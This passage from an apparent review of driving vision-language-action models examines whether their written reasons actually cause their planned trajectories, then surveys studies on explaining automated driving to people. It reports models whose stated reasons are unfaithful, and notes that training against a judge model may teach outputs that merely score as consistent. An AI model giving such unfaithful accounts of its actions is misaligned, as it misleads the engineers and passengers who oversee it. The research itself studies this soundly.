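Removing either the written reasons or the images made no noticeable difference to planning, but removing the car's motion and route made it much worse. This reliance on motion and route is the same shortcut that let planners do well on nuScenes without cameras. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasons are a by-product of training and that the model does not use them to get from the scene to the plan.

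Comparing separately trained models cannot establish how any one model uses its text, so the researchers also intervened while the full model was running. When they replaced the driving decision in its written reasons with an incompatible one from another scene, the closed-loop score fell from 92.38 to 92.17. Replacing the images with a contradictory scene gave a score of 92.27.

In a further test, the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded past path, so that a drift to the left appeared as a drift to the right. In every output they inspected by hand, the model still wrote correct reasons for the manoeuvre in the images, such as a left turn, but then planned the opposite one. They also added a false sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's actual speed. This moved the plan's endpoint by 5.89 metres on average, about twice as far as that speed would have carried the car.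 Any planner should respond to its speed reading, but this one overreacted even though the camera images showed that the reading was wrong.

The attention figures are harder to interpret. While the model wrote the trajectory, its final layer gave 27% of its attention to the motion and route text, 19% to the written reasons and less than 2% to the images. Song and colleagues take this as support for their conclusion. But the written reasons barely affected the score despite receiving 19% of the attention, so this looks like another case where attention is a poor guide to influence.

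The evidence is strong for these models and this benchmark, though three seconds is a short time. A car's current motion largely determines where it will be one second from now, but is much less useful for deciding whether it should wait for a pedestrian. The average score could also hide changes in individual scenes, because two different trajectories can earn the same score. The reinforcement learning that failed to repair the connection between the reasons and the driving rewarded position, speed and correct formatting, but not the content of the reasons, so its failure does not show that better-targeted training would also fail.

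### Editing the reasons

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST directly examined changes in the trajectory in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They tested the released versions of AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. The two Alpamayo models share an architecture, but only version 1.5 had received reinforcement learning. The tests used 799 scenes from the validation subset of DriveLM, which builds on nuScenes, and 349 driving events from the validation subset of NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV.

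The researchers let each model write its reasons, edited them, and had it plan again with the same images and random seed. In some edits, they deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. In others, they changed the stated decision by swapping in one from another scene, having a language model rewrite it (turning "nudge left" into "nudge right", for instance), or negating it with a template such as "the path ahead is clear, so there is no need to stop".

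Even a harmless change of wording can shift a trajectory slightly. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each set of reasons without changing the meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

$$\Delta_T(s)=d_T(s)-d_{\text{paraphrase}}(s)$$

For a scene *s* and a type of edit *T*, *d* is the average distance between the trajectory after the edit and the one from the model's unedited reasons. If rewriting the decision moves the trajectory by 0.9 metres and paraphrasing moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect of the changed meaning is 0.6 metres. For scale, the trajectory's movement was also measured with the cameras blanked. All figures below are in metres.

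| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Filler | Decision swapped | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
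| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. On average, the three changed decisions affected AutoVLA only about 3% as much as the camera input did on DriveLM, and 5% as much on PhysicalAI-AV. AutoVLA evidently needs something where its reasons normally go, perhaps because that space was never empty in training, but the stated decision has little influence on the path. Changing ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it.

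Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model that responded clearly whether the decision was rewritten, swapped or negated. Rewriting had the largest effect, at 19.46% of the camera effect. Alpamayo-R1 responded to rewritten decisions but hardly at all to swapped or negated ones. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened the connection between the written reasons and the driving, but this is only a guess because there was just one model of each kind.

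Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's written reasons (0.005 in the table) changed its trajectory no more than paraphrasing them did, but a false sentence did change it. The reasons can therefore influence the car, but it would usually go much the same way without them, so an explanation that cites them as the cause of an ordinary trajectory would usually be wrong.

The 19.46% is difficult to interpret on its own. Blanking the cameras is an extreme intervention, so we shouldn't expect any edited sentence to have as large an effect. The expected effect also depends on the decision. Changing "nudge right" to "nudge left" should move the car by perhaps a metre, so an average shift of 0.64 metres could be most of the expected change. Changing "stop" to "proceed" at 30 km/h should move the endpoint by tens of metres, so 0.64 metres would be almost nothing. Separate results for stops and nudges would be much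 more informative than the overall average.

A weak response to false text can also be desirable. In one of the negated examples, the text says to proceed while a pedestrian is on the crossing, and a planner that followed it would hit the pedestrian. NVIDIA warns that models trained on its labels can hallucinate causes that are not in the scene. If engineers make the trajectory depend entirely on the text, the explanation is faithful, but a wrong sentence can cause a crash. Letting the images override the text makes the car safer, but then its stated reasons are sometimes not the real ones. The KAIST results suggest that current models are much closer to this second arrangement, mostly without anyone having designed them that way.

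### Removing the object from the scene

To test whether the written reasons depend on what is in the scene, the KAIST team used image-editing software to erase the object that a model had named as its reason. They chose the software by asking five people to rate edited clips for realism and completeness, and it averaged 4.61 out of 5. It also removes shadows and reflections, so a model can't infer an erased truck from its shadow. After checking the results by hand, the team had 157 removals for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

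None of the new reasons referred to the erased object as present or relevant. This is encouraging, because a model that had only memorised typical reasons would sometimes have kept mentioning it. But the trajectory did not always follow the new reason. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's original reason described nudging right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the truck erased, the new reason described nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed about the same.

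Manalu and colleagues give examples of this disagreement but do not say how often it happens. Checking whether a model stops mentioning something that is no longer visible is also a fairly weak test. Suppose the planner brakes because of brake lights but writes "slowing for the pedestrian". If the pedestrian disappears from the images, the sentence will change, but the car will still brake. The pedestrian is a credible reason for the braking only if the sentence and the braking both change.

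### Stated direction and actual direction

The KAIST team also checked unedited outputs. For every scene in which a model's reasons committed it to going left or right, they checked whether the planned trajectory ended on that side. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both about what chance would give.

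This nearly reverses the ranking from the editing test. AutoVLA describes its direction accurately, but changing its stated decision hardly affects where it goes. Alpamayo-1.5 responds more to such changes, but its stated direction does not predict where its trajectory ends. A model's score for describing its actions accurately therefore does not show how much its stated decisions affect them, or vice versa.

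AutoVLA's text probably matches the car's trajectory because both depend on the driving instruction the model receives as input. An instruction to turn left could lead the model both to write "left" and to steer left. Passengers could still rely on the text to learn which way the car was about to turn, but an engineer who tried to correct a bad turn by correcting the text would probably fail.

The Alpamayo figures may be unfair to those models, because the models' reasons often mention small movements within a lane. NVIDIA's labelling scheme uses "in-lane nudge" for a temporary offset that gives an obstacle more room, after which the car can return to the centre. The nudge may be over by the end of a 6.4-second trajectory, so the side where the trajectory ends is weak evidence about the nudge.

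Bends make matters worse. If the researchers measured sides from the car's starting direction, as is usual, then a road of radius *R* moves a car that has travelled a distance *d* sideways by roughly

$$y \approx \frac{d^2}{2R}$$

At 30 km/h, a car covers about 53 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a gentle left-hand bend with a radius of 300 metres, that puts it about 4.7 metres to the left of a straight line. A half-metre nudge to the right still leaves it 4.2 metres to the left, so the test counts a correctly performed nudge as a contradiction. With enough nudges on left and right bends, a model that did exactly what it wrote would score close to 50%.

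The other figures fit this suspicion. For AutoVLA on DriveLM, the typical endpoints of "left" and "right" trajectories were 7.06 metres apart, as expected if most of its statements concerned proper turns. For Alpamayo-1.5, they were 0.01 metres apart. Such a small gap could mean that the text is unrelated to the steering, or that a nudge doesn't show up at the endpoint. *Alpamayo-R1* itself reports much better agreement after reinforcement learning, using rules that compare the text with the steering and speed changes along the trajectory.

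The truck example avoids this problem because the model produced nearly the same path for "nudge right" and "nudge left" on the same bend. So the written reason and the path are disconnected in at least some scenes. Researchers could measure this properly by changing "left" to "right" in a fixed scene and checking whether the path shifts to the right of the original. The KAIST team already has the edited trajectories, but the distances it reports don't include the direction of the shift.

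### Training for consistency

If ordinary training does not connect the reasons to the driving, developers can try to reward the connection. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning. They compared Alpamayo's outputs in 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectories often improved even when an annotator judged the reasons unchanged or worse, so better driving is not good evidence of better reasons.

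Their planner writes a description of the scene, a justification, and a decision about speed and steering, and then outputs a trajectory. A second model, Pinocchio, checks five links:

- the images and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the trajectory
- the justification and the trajectory

Foutter and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to label links as consistent or inconsistent. In a sample of 100 outputs, Gemini's labels matched the majority judgment of four human annotators in 87–95% of cases, depending on the link. They trained Pinocchio on Gemini's labels, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 87%. During reinforcement learning, the planner received a reward for accurate trajectories plus the logarithm of Pinocchio's confidence that each link was consistent. A confidence of 90% lowers the reward by about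 0.1 points and a confidence of 10% lowers it by 2.3, so the planner can raise its reward most by fixing obvious contradictions.

They trained on American driving and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, with Gemini as the judge of consistency.

| Training | Average error | All five links consistent | Trajectory fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 43.2% |
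| Reward for accurate trajectories | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reward for matching expert reasons | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Compared with rewarding trajectories alone, Pinocchio raised overall consistency by 18 percentage points and increased the average error by about 4%. That seems a reasonable trade-off for reasons that match the driving much more often. The gain over rewarding a match with expert reasons is only 4 points, and that method's scene descriptions were consistent with the images more often (76.9% of cases, compared with 69.2% for Pinocchio). Gemini supplied both Pinocchio's training labels and the final grades, so part of the improvement may come from learning to produce outputs that Gemini grades as consistent. Having people grade the final outputs would help test this.

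The researchers also hoped that consistent reasons would help in rare emergencies. They used an image model to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes, then counted how often a planner both recognised the hazard and responded because of it. The Pinocchio-trained planner did so in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes instead of three, which the researchers describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. A difference of two scenes is too small to support a safety claim, and the planner still failed in more than 90% of scenes. The generated images are unlike the models' training data, which may explain some of the failures.

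### Why consistency does not prove faithfulness

Foutter and colleagues are careful about what their reward can achieve. They define a strict form of faithfulness in which each stage depends only on the one before it, so the images determine the description, the description determines the justification, and so on down to the trajectory. Changing the decision from "keep lane" to "turn right" would then have to produce a right turn, with no other route by which the images could keep the car in its lane. They write overall consistency as

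$$\mathcal{F}=\prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v)$$

where *R* is 1 if a pair of linked stages is consistent and 0 if it is not. One inconsistent link therefore makes the whole product zero.

Their proof assumes a perfect judge of consistency. If a model is faithful in the strict sense, everything relevant in a later stage must come through the earlier ones, so the judge will find every link consistent and the product will be 1. An inconsistent output therefore shows that the model was not strictly faithful. But a consistent output does not show that the model was faithful, because a model can compute its trajectory directly from the images and also write a description, a justification and a decision that happen to fit it. Every link is then consistent, even though the text had no part in choosing the trajectory. AutoVLA's accurate statements about its direction seem to be a mild example.

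The necessity half of the proof also assumes that a stage that depends on the previous one is consistent with it. But a faulty planner could steer right whenever its text reads "left", and left whenever it reads "right". The text would completely control the steering, yet a judge would find every turn inconsistent with it. A stage can therefore also depend on the previous one without agreeing with it, and Alpamayo-1.5 may do this to some extent.

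Strict faithfulness, where the trajectory depends only on the text, may not be a sensible goal for a car, because the words "turn right" don't specify where the kerb is. A workable standard would let the text determine the decision and the images supply the geometry of the road. Tang and colleagues recommend testing at a similar level of detail.

Foutter and colleagues also trained one planner with a reward based on swapping its reasons for others, which comes closer to testing cause and effect. Its overall consistency was 43.9%, barely higher than that of a planner rewarded only for accurate trajectories. But consistency is the wrong measure for that experiment. Running the KAIST edits on both planners would show whether either kind of training made the trajectory depend more on the text.

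Until someone does this, a consistency check is most useful when a planner fails it. In one of the edited scenes, a planner trained only for accurate trajectories wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then sped up. An engineer can detect that mismatch automatically and investigate. But a planner that brakes in response to brake lights and writes "slowing for the pedestrian" whenever a pedestrian is in view will pass all five checks, even though its stated reason is false.

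## What drivers and passengers need to be told, and when

A complete and faithful account of why a car braked would be too long for anyone to use. It would have to cover the pedestrian, the painted stripes, the wet road, the car behind and the millions of weights that turned these into a trajectory. People don't explain things to each other this way. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and drew four conclusions that he thought most AI researchers had missed. People pick one or two causes out of many. They want to know why something happened instead of something else. Causes help them understand more than probabilities do. Explanation is also part of a conversation, so the explainer takes account of what the listener seems to know already.

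The contrast with "something else" allows a short answer. *Explainable AI* (2017), a companion paper, writes the question as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the event and Q is what the listener expected. The answer only has to cover the difference between the two. If a passenger expected the car to slow gently and it braked hard, the answer is that the pedestrian came out from behind a van. It need not mention the crossing, which would have been there in either case. If the passenger expected the car to carry on, the answer is simply that there was a pedestrian. The car has no direct way to detect what the passenger expected.

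The review *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2025) describes an experiment in which explaining why the car did not act differently helped people's understanding most.

Picking one or two causes is riskier. Miller notes that cognitive biases influence which causes people choose, and a system that imitates people will tend to choose the cause its listener finds most natural. If a planner has learned to brake for brake lights, such a system will still tend to cite the pedestrian. A faithful explanation can leave out most of the causes, but the ones it includes must have affected the trajectory.

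### One log entry, three recipients

Suppose the car's log for the crossing records a speed of 8.3 metres per second and a pedestrian at the right-hand kerb 18 metres ahead, detected with 87% confidence. It also gives a 62% chance that the pedestrian will enter the road and a planned deceleration of 2.2 metres per second squared. Hardly anyone but an engineer could use this information.

*From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary* (2022) suggests a pattern for rewriting the entry. The driver whose commentary it analyses usually announced an observation and then a plan. The observation gave the type of road user, what they were doing and where they were. Rewritten this way, the entry becomes "pedestrian stepping out on the right, giving way".

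A driver supervising a level 2 car can feel the braking, so "pedestrian, right" is enough and takes less time to hear than a message that also mentions the braking. It would also help the driver to know what the car has failed to detect, such as a cyclist on the left, but an explanation of the braking will not reveal that.

A robotaxi passenger may not wonder why the car has stopped until it has been still for a while. The screen can show "Waiting for someone to cross" once the car has stopped, and a passenger who wants more detail can ask.

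A pedestrian wants to know whether the car will stop for them, not why. They can mostly tell if the car starts slowing visibly from a good distance, perhaps with the help of a light that shows it is giving way. A sign telling them to cross would go too far, because traffic in the next lane might not stop.

None of these people can do much with 87% or 62%, which fits Miller's conclusion about probabilities. But leaving out uncertainty would be a mistake. *When2Talk* (2026), a paper on when in-car assistants should speak, cites evidence that communicating uncertainty can help people judge what an automated car can do. A message such as "Heavy rain, cameras can't see far" communicates uncertainty by giving its cause instead of a number.

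Researchers often don't say who their explanations are for. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues reviewed 135 papers published between 2018 and 2023, and only 67 named the intended recipient. Drivers were the recipients in 32 of those papers, pedestrians in 16, passengers in 8, both drivers and passengers in 7, and other vehicles in 4. The other 68 papers seemed to be for technical users, so many of their explanations may suit the people they were meant for. Passengers were recipients in only 15 papers, so designers of driverless taxis have little of this research to draw on.

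The review also suggests that the need for explanation may be greatest at intermediate levels of automation, where drivers have to supervise a car that mostly drives itself.

### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

The best-known experiment on what to tell drivers comes from Stanford. In *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 students drove a 12-kilometre simulator course for about half an hour. They drove themselves, but the car braked automatically when something such as debris or a jaywalker appeared. A quarter heard how the car was acting ("Car is braking"), a quarter heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a quarter heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead") and the rest heard no message.

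Students who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both what the car was doing and why. Koo and colleagues think drivers who hear only "Car is braking" relax because they assume the car is in control, even though the students still had to steer. But students who heard both the action and the reason felt the most anxious, annoyed and frustrated. Students responded best to the reason alone, and those who heard a reason rated the car as more intelligent, helpful and reliable.

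The evidence for this well-known safety result is weaker than its reputation. The researchers compared six measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and only the road-edge count differed between groups. If the messages had no effect and the measures were independent, at least one of the six would differ this much by chance about 6% of the time. "Obstacle ahead" also made no difference compared with silence. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a badly chosen message does harm than that a good one helps.

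The figures for people's feelings are puzzling too. According to the paper, a higher score means better feelings, but the text describes the full sentence as the worst even though it scored 15.57, against 11.75 for groups not told how the car was acting. The printed figures are probably from before the researchers reversed the scale, in which case the conclusion stands.

Wang's dissertation, *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, reports a simulator study of 39 drivers in which people preferred more information, but it may have slowed their response to hazards. This is almost the opposite of the Stanford result, where people disliked the longer message but drove better with it. The two studies used different kinds of car, since Wang studied level 3 automation and the Stanford students steered throughout. But they suggest that the effect of four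 extra words depends on whether they remind a driver to steer or have to be read while a hazard approaches.

### Before or after the car acts

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) tested when a car should explain its actions in *Look Who's Talking Now*, a simulator study with 32 people at the University of Michigan. The simulated car was at level 4, so nobody had to watch the road. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events in each. On one drive, the car gave its explanation seven seconds before acting, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On another, it gave the explanation within a second after acting. On a third, it gave no explanation, and on the remaining drive it asked for permission.

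People gave the highest trust ratings when the car explained itself before it acted. When Du and colleagues averaged the results for early and late explanations, they found no advantage over giving no explanation. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, concludes in the University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers* that explanations "in and of themselves aren't necessarily good things". Asking permission didn't help much either, and people rated the car that asked as less intelligent than the one that explained its plan and then acted.

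Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the drives, but average anxiety was only 2.59 on a scale from 1 to 7, which left little room for an explanation to reduce it. In an earlier experiment that Du and colleagues cite, advance explanations did lower anxiety, but the drivers in it had to do some of the driving themselves.

The study lists different events for each condition. The early explanations covered an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car, while the late ones included a truck that had stopped abruptly. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from the events rather than the timing. Repeating the experiment with the same events in every condition would settle this.

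A car also can't always give seven seconds' warning. At 30 km/h, it reaches a pedestrian 18 metres ahead in just over two seconds. It can announce a detour or a blocked lane in advance, but in an emergency it has to brake first and explain later. A late explanation may still be worth giving. Du and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Körber and colleagues in which explaining a takeover request afterwards did not significantly raise trust, but people felt they better understood the system and the reasons for the request.

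### Which moments call for an explanation

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, showed 18 people 38 short driving clips and asked them to imagine they were passengers. After each clip, the participants rated from 1 to 10 how necessary an explanation was. Average ratings ranged from 2.27 to 8.22 across clips, so the situation clearly mattered. But people also disagreed a lot about the same clip, with ratings typically spread about 3 points either side of the average.

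The kind of manoeuvre was a poor guide to the ratings:

| Type of clip | Correlation with need for explanation |
|---|---|
| Near-crash | 0.18 |
| Merging or changing lane | 0.12 |
| Slowing down | 0.11 |
| Parking | 0.10 |
| Pedestrians | 0.02 |
| Stop sign | 0.01 |

Even the near-crash figure accounts for only about 3% of the variation. Shen and colleagues suggest that the need for an explanation depends on whether anything unexpected happens, which fits Miller's account. A passenger who sees a pedestrian and feels the car slow down gets what they expected, so there is no contrast to explain.

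In the study, ratings varied least for a clip of sudden braking and most for a clip of a car gradually speeding up. Other researchers often cite the study for finding that people agree about near-crashes and disagree about ordinary driving, which is plausible but rests mainly on those two clips. People who described themselves as aggressive drivers, or whose habits suggested it, gave ratings 18% lower than cautious drivers did, so a single setting is unlikely to suit both groups.

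For drivers, *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) recommends alerts when the automated system initiates a decision, when driving conditions change substantially, when the car issues a takeover request, and when a sensor fails. In most of these cases, the driver's job may be about to change, which seems a better criterion for alerts than how dramatic the manoeuvre looks.

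In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) studied passengers in real vehicles rather than a laboratory. Mixed-reality graphics showed the passengers what the car had detected, what it was attending to, or both, either constantly or only in risky traffic. Showing what the car had detected improved trust, perceived safety and awareness of the situation without adding mental effort, even though it gave no reason for the car's actions. They also found that estimated traffic risk could be used to decide when to show the graphics, which would help passengers who feel overwhelmed. In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues have since built a dataset for assessing when passengers want explanations.

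The on-road result is convenient for designers because detections are much easier to display than reasons. It is also a little worrying, because passengers would presumably be just as reassured by the detections on the screen in PARA-Drive, which have no effect on the trajectory.

### Explaining only what the driver has missed

Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, propose a different trigger for explanations, based on what the driver has already noticed. They argue that when a car slows for a pedestrian, an explanation is critical for safety if the driver hasn't seen the pedestrian, but otherwise it is redundant and gives the driver more to process. Their framework would track the driver's gaze to estimate what they have seen, and explain only what they have missed.

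The framework also covers two kinds of surprise, in which the driver sees what is happening but doesn't understand it. The car may behave differently from what the driver expects, or the driver may see something that doesn't belong on the road, such as a mattress on a motorway, without knowing what it means for the car. Rakotonirainy and colleagues expect drivers to need less explanation as they get used to a behaviour, and more again in new or risky situations.

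Explaining only the hazards a driver hasn't noticed is a sensible way to reduce unnecessary messages, but the pedestrian example assumes that the car is slowing because of the pedestrian. In the CW-Net road test, the safety driver thought the planner had responded to a cyclist, when a separate emergency system had stopped the car. Because the driver already knew about the cyclist, this approach would have given no explanation and left the wrong belief uncorrected. The framework does allow for wrong expectations about the car, but an eye tracker cannot measure what someone believes, and the system would need a faithful explanation of the stop to detect that the belief was wrong.

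The framework is mostly a proposal so far. Its main evidence is the spoken reasoning of 37 experienced drivers, some of them driving instructors, whose explanations varied with the driving context. Rakotonirainy and colleagues are turning these patterns into templates and plan to test them on passengers during a continuous automated drive. It is better to base explanations on what good drivers say than on what developers imagine. But a template fixes only the form of an explanation, and a false reason for a stop can sound more convincing when it is phrased as an expert would phrase it.

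### Explanations that expose or contain mistakes

Passengers can more easily notice that an explanation is wrong when it is specific. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, studied this with 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. Participants heard explanations that were either vague enough to conceal perception errors or specific, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane". The specific explanations came in two versions, one exposing few perception errors and the other many. Every participant heard all three versions, and none could take control of the car.

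Anxiety rose as the specific explanations exposed more errors. People's desire to take over also differed between the vague explanations and the specific ones with many errors. The effect on how safe people felt is less clear, because the paper gives two accounts of it. According to its abstract, people felt less safe with vague explanations that hid errors. According to its introduction, vagueness had no significant effect on perceived safety, which dropped only when specific explanations exposed more errors. So there is decent evidence that revealing errors makes passengers anxious, but much less evidence that vague explanations make them feel safe.

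Omeiza and colleagues point out that some perception errors are harmless, such as mistaking a van for a bus. It may be kinder to hide these from a passenger who can't do anything about them. But an explanation such as "stopping for an obstacle" can also hide a more serious error from the passenger, because it is still true when the car has mistaken a cyclist for a post. That error could matter a few seconds later, when the light changes and the cyclist moves off. A supervising driver needs to know about the error with the cyclist, and an engineer would want to know about both.

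*What Did My Car Say?* (2024) describes an experiment that varied the correctness of explanations. Participants watched videos of automated driving with explanations on the dashboard display and in a synthetic voice. When the car slowed for a pedestrian, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". In the low-error condition, the explanation gave the right action but the wrong reason, a cyclist. In the high-error condition, both the action and the reason were wrong ("Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road").

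*When2Talk* lists correctness among the factors that have influenced how people evaluate such explanations. This is expected, because anyone looking through the windscreen can see when an explanation mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist. The experiment did not cover explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. An explanation that correctly mentioned the pedestrian would count as accurate even if the planner had braked in response to brake lights.

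Explaining a failure correctly may not be enough either. *Transparency Communication in Autonomous Driving through Uni- and Multimodal Feedback Modalities* (Schneider, 2025) reports four experiments with first-time passengers, using simulators, virtual reality and set-ups in which a hidden person acts as the automated system. Feedback across the thesis included lights, sounds, text, augmented reality and touch. In the first three experiments, telling passengers what the car perceived and intended improved their experience, understanding and feelings of safety and control. The fourth, on non-critical failures, showed the limits of this approach, and Schneider concludes that such situations need a different one. Perhaps passengers who learn of a minor fault they cannot fix would rather hear what will happen next than why the fault occurred.

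### Calibrated trust

These studies measure different outcomes, and a design that improves one may worsen another. Körber and colleagues improved people's sense of understanding without significantly raising their trust. Rakotonirainy and colleagues cite research in which explaining what detected objects meant for the car's behaviour produced the highest trust but increased mental workload. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) reports that well-designed explanations helped drivers orient themselves in unexpected situations, assess the car's behaviour accurately and trust it more. Measuring only trust would have missed the improvement in understanding.

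The outcome that explanations should prioritize depends on who is in the car. For a level 2 or level 3 driver, being able to predict what the car will do and take over well should come before feeling relaxed. Comfort is a reasonable goal for a passenger in a driverless taxi, but hiding a serious fault to provide it would distort the passenger's decision to get in, which depends partly on trust.

In many of the experiments, higher trust counts as a success. This was fair in the Michigan study, because the simulated car's actions were always reasonable. But the same explanations might have raised trust just as much in a car that regularly missed cyclists, and the experiment could not have shown that the trust was misplaced.

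Calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is in each situation, is a better goal than high trust. The invented figures below show how the two differ. The first row shows how often a car handles the situation without help, and the other rows show how often a driver expects it to.

| | On the motorway | Near a cyclist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual reliability | 99% | 90% | 94.5% |
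| Driver who gets no explanations | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Driver who gets reassuring explanations | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Driver who learns that the car is poor with cyclists | 99% | 90% | 94.5% |

A trust questionnaire with a single overall score would rank reassuring explanations first and informative ones last, without showing how trust varies by situation. Of all the drivers, those given informative explanations have the most trust in the car on the motorway and the least near a cyclist. Drivers given reassuring explanations expect the car to fail near one cyclist in 50, when it fails near one in ten, so they will probably be slow to brake.

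Trust can also be too low. A driver who keeps overriding a car that brakes correctly for pedestrians makes it more dangerous, and a message such as "pedestrian, right" might prevent that. But if the car is unreliable everywhere, an explanation that raises trust is harmful even if every statement in it is true. It would reassure the driver by leaving things out, for example by giving the reasons for a hundred good stops and none of the bad ones.

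To test calibration, researchers have to vary how well the car performs and check whether people's trust follows. Asking people to predict what the car will do, as the online CW-Net studies did, comes closer to measuring calibration than asking how much they trust it. Demonstrations and training can also calibrate trust. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues describe one study in which drivers quickly adjusted their trust once the car clearly demonstrated its limitations. In another, trained drivers reacted faster in emergencies and had better-calibrated trust than untrained drivers. Half an hour of instruction on what a car cannot do might achieve more than months of messages about what it is doing, so researchers should test the two against each other before assuming that explanations are needed.

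### From the simulator to the daily commute

Much of this evidence comes from people's first hour with a car. In the Michigan simulator, something unexpected happened every minute or two. A car that gave explanations that often would give 15 to 30 on a 30-minute commute, or 600 to 1,200 in a month of 20 working days with two trips a day. Shen and colleagues wondered whether people would switch such a feature off, or stop listening and miss an important message, but they could not determine this from their survey. Schneider's thesis lists long-term studies and more real-world driving as future work.

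Participants in an experiment also know that they are in no danger. This probably distorts ratings of fear and trust more than it distorts whether people understand a sentence, so the finding that people got more from "Obstacle ahead" than from "Car is braking" seems more likely to hold on the road than any particular trust score. Reaction times are probably distorted to a degree between these two, because people in a laboratory are paying attention and waiting for something to happen, while a commuter may be answering email. Schneider deliberately excluded secondary tasks, and *When2Talk* notes that such tasks change how people receive different forms of explanation.

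The samples are also narrow. The Stanford drivers were all students aged 18 to 27, and Koo and colleagues warn that elderly drivers may perceive and react more slowly. Du's participants averaged 27 years old, and most of Shen's 18 participants were college students. A 75-year-old with poor hearing may have much more use for a driverless car than any of them, but may not hear a spoken alert that works for a student.

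Kim and colleagues' work on real roads is a better guide to how passengers feel in traffic, although few taxis have the mixed-reality graphics it used. A carmaker could learn much more about supervising drivers by switching explanations on in half its cars for several months, then counting how often drivers take over when they need to and how often they do so for no good reason. A robotaxi company would learn less from such a trial because its passengers never take over, but it would find out how many turn the explanations off.

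## Delivering explanations inside a moving car

A car keeps moving while its software produces a message such as "pedestrian, right" to display. At 50 km/h, it covers 13.9 metres every second. If a VLA model takes 20 milliseconds to generate each token, a 40-token explanation takes 0.8 seconds, during which the car travels about 11 metres.

If the model writes its reasons before it produces a new trajectory, the car keeps following the previous one in the meantime. If a pedestrian has just stepped out, that trajectory doesn't account for them. Hard braking from 50 km/h takes about 12 metres, and waiting for the explanation nearly doubles the distance the car needs to stop.

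### Measured delays

Real models can be faster than this, partly because they generate less text. *FlashDrive* (2026), a paper on speeding up VLA models, reports that Alpamayo 1 took 704 milliseconds to go from images to a trajectory. Generating the reasons took 262.5 milliseconds of that, at 56.5 tokens per second, or about 15 tokens. After optimization, the whole process took 155 milliseconds, including about 50 milliseconds for the text.

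In November 2026, NVIDIA reported that Alpamayo 2 Edge, its model for use inside the car, takes 160–190 milliseconds to go from camera image to trajectory on the company's DRIVE AGX Thor computer. The figure comes from a summary that NVIDIA's page labels as AI-generated, and it does not show how much of that time the text adds. *Alpamayo-R1* gives 99 milliseconds for road tests of the earlier model, about a seventh of the unoptimized time in *FlashDrive*. The hardware, software or model size presumably differed, so latency figures are hard to interpret without those details.

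| Step | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 40 tokens at 20 ms each | 0.80 s | 11.1 m |
| Alpamayo 1, writing its reasons | 0.26 s | 3.6 m |
| Alpamayo 1, images to trajectory | 0.70 s | 9.8 m |
| Alpamayo 1 after optimization, images to trajectory | 0.16 s | 2.2 m |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge, images to trajectory | 0.16–0.19 s | 2.2–2.6 m |
| Speaking a ten-word sentence aloud | 4 s | 56 m |

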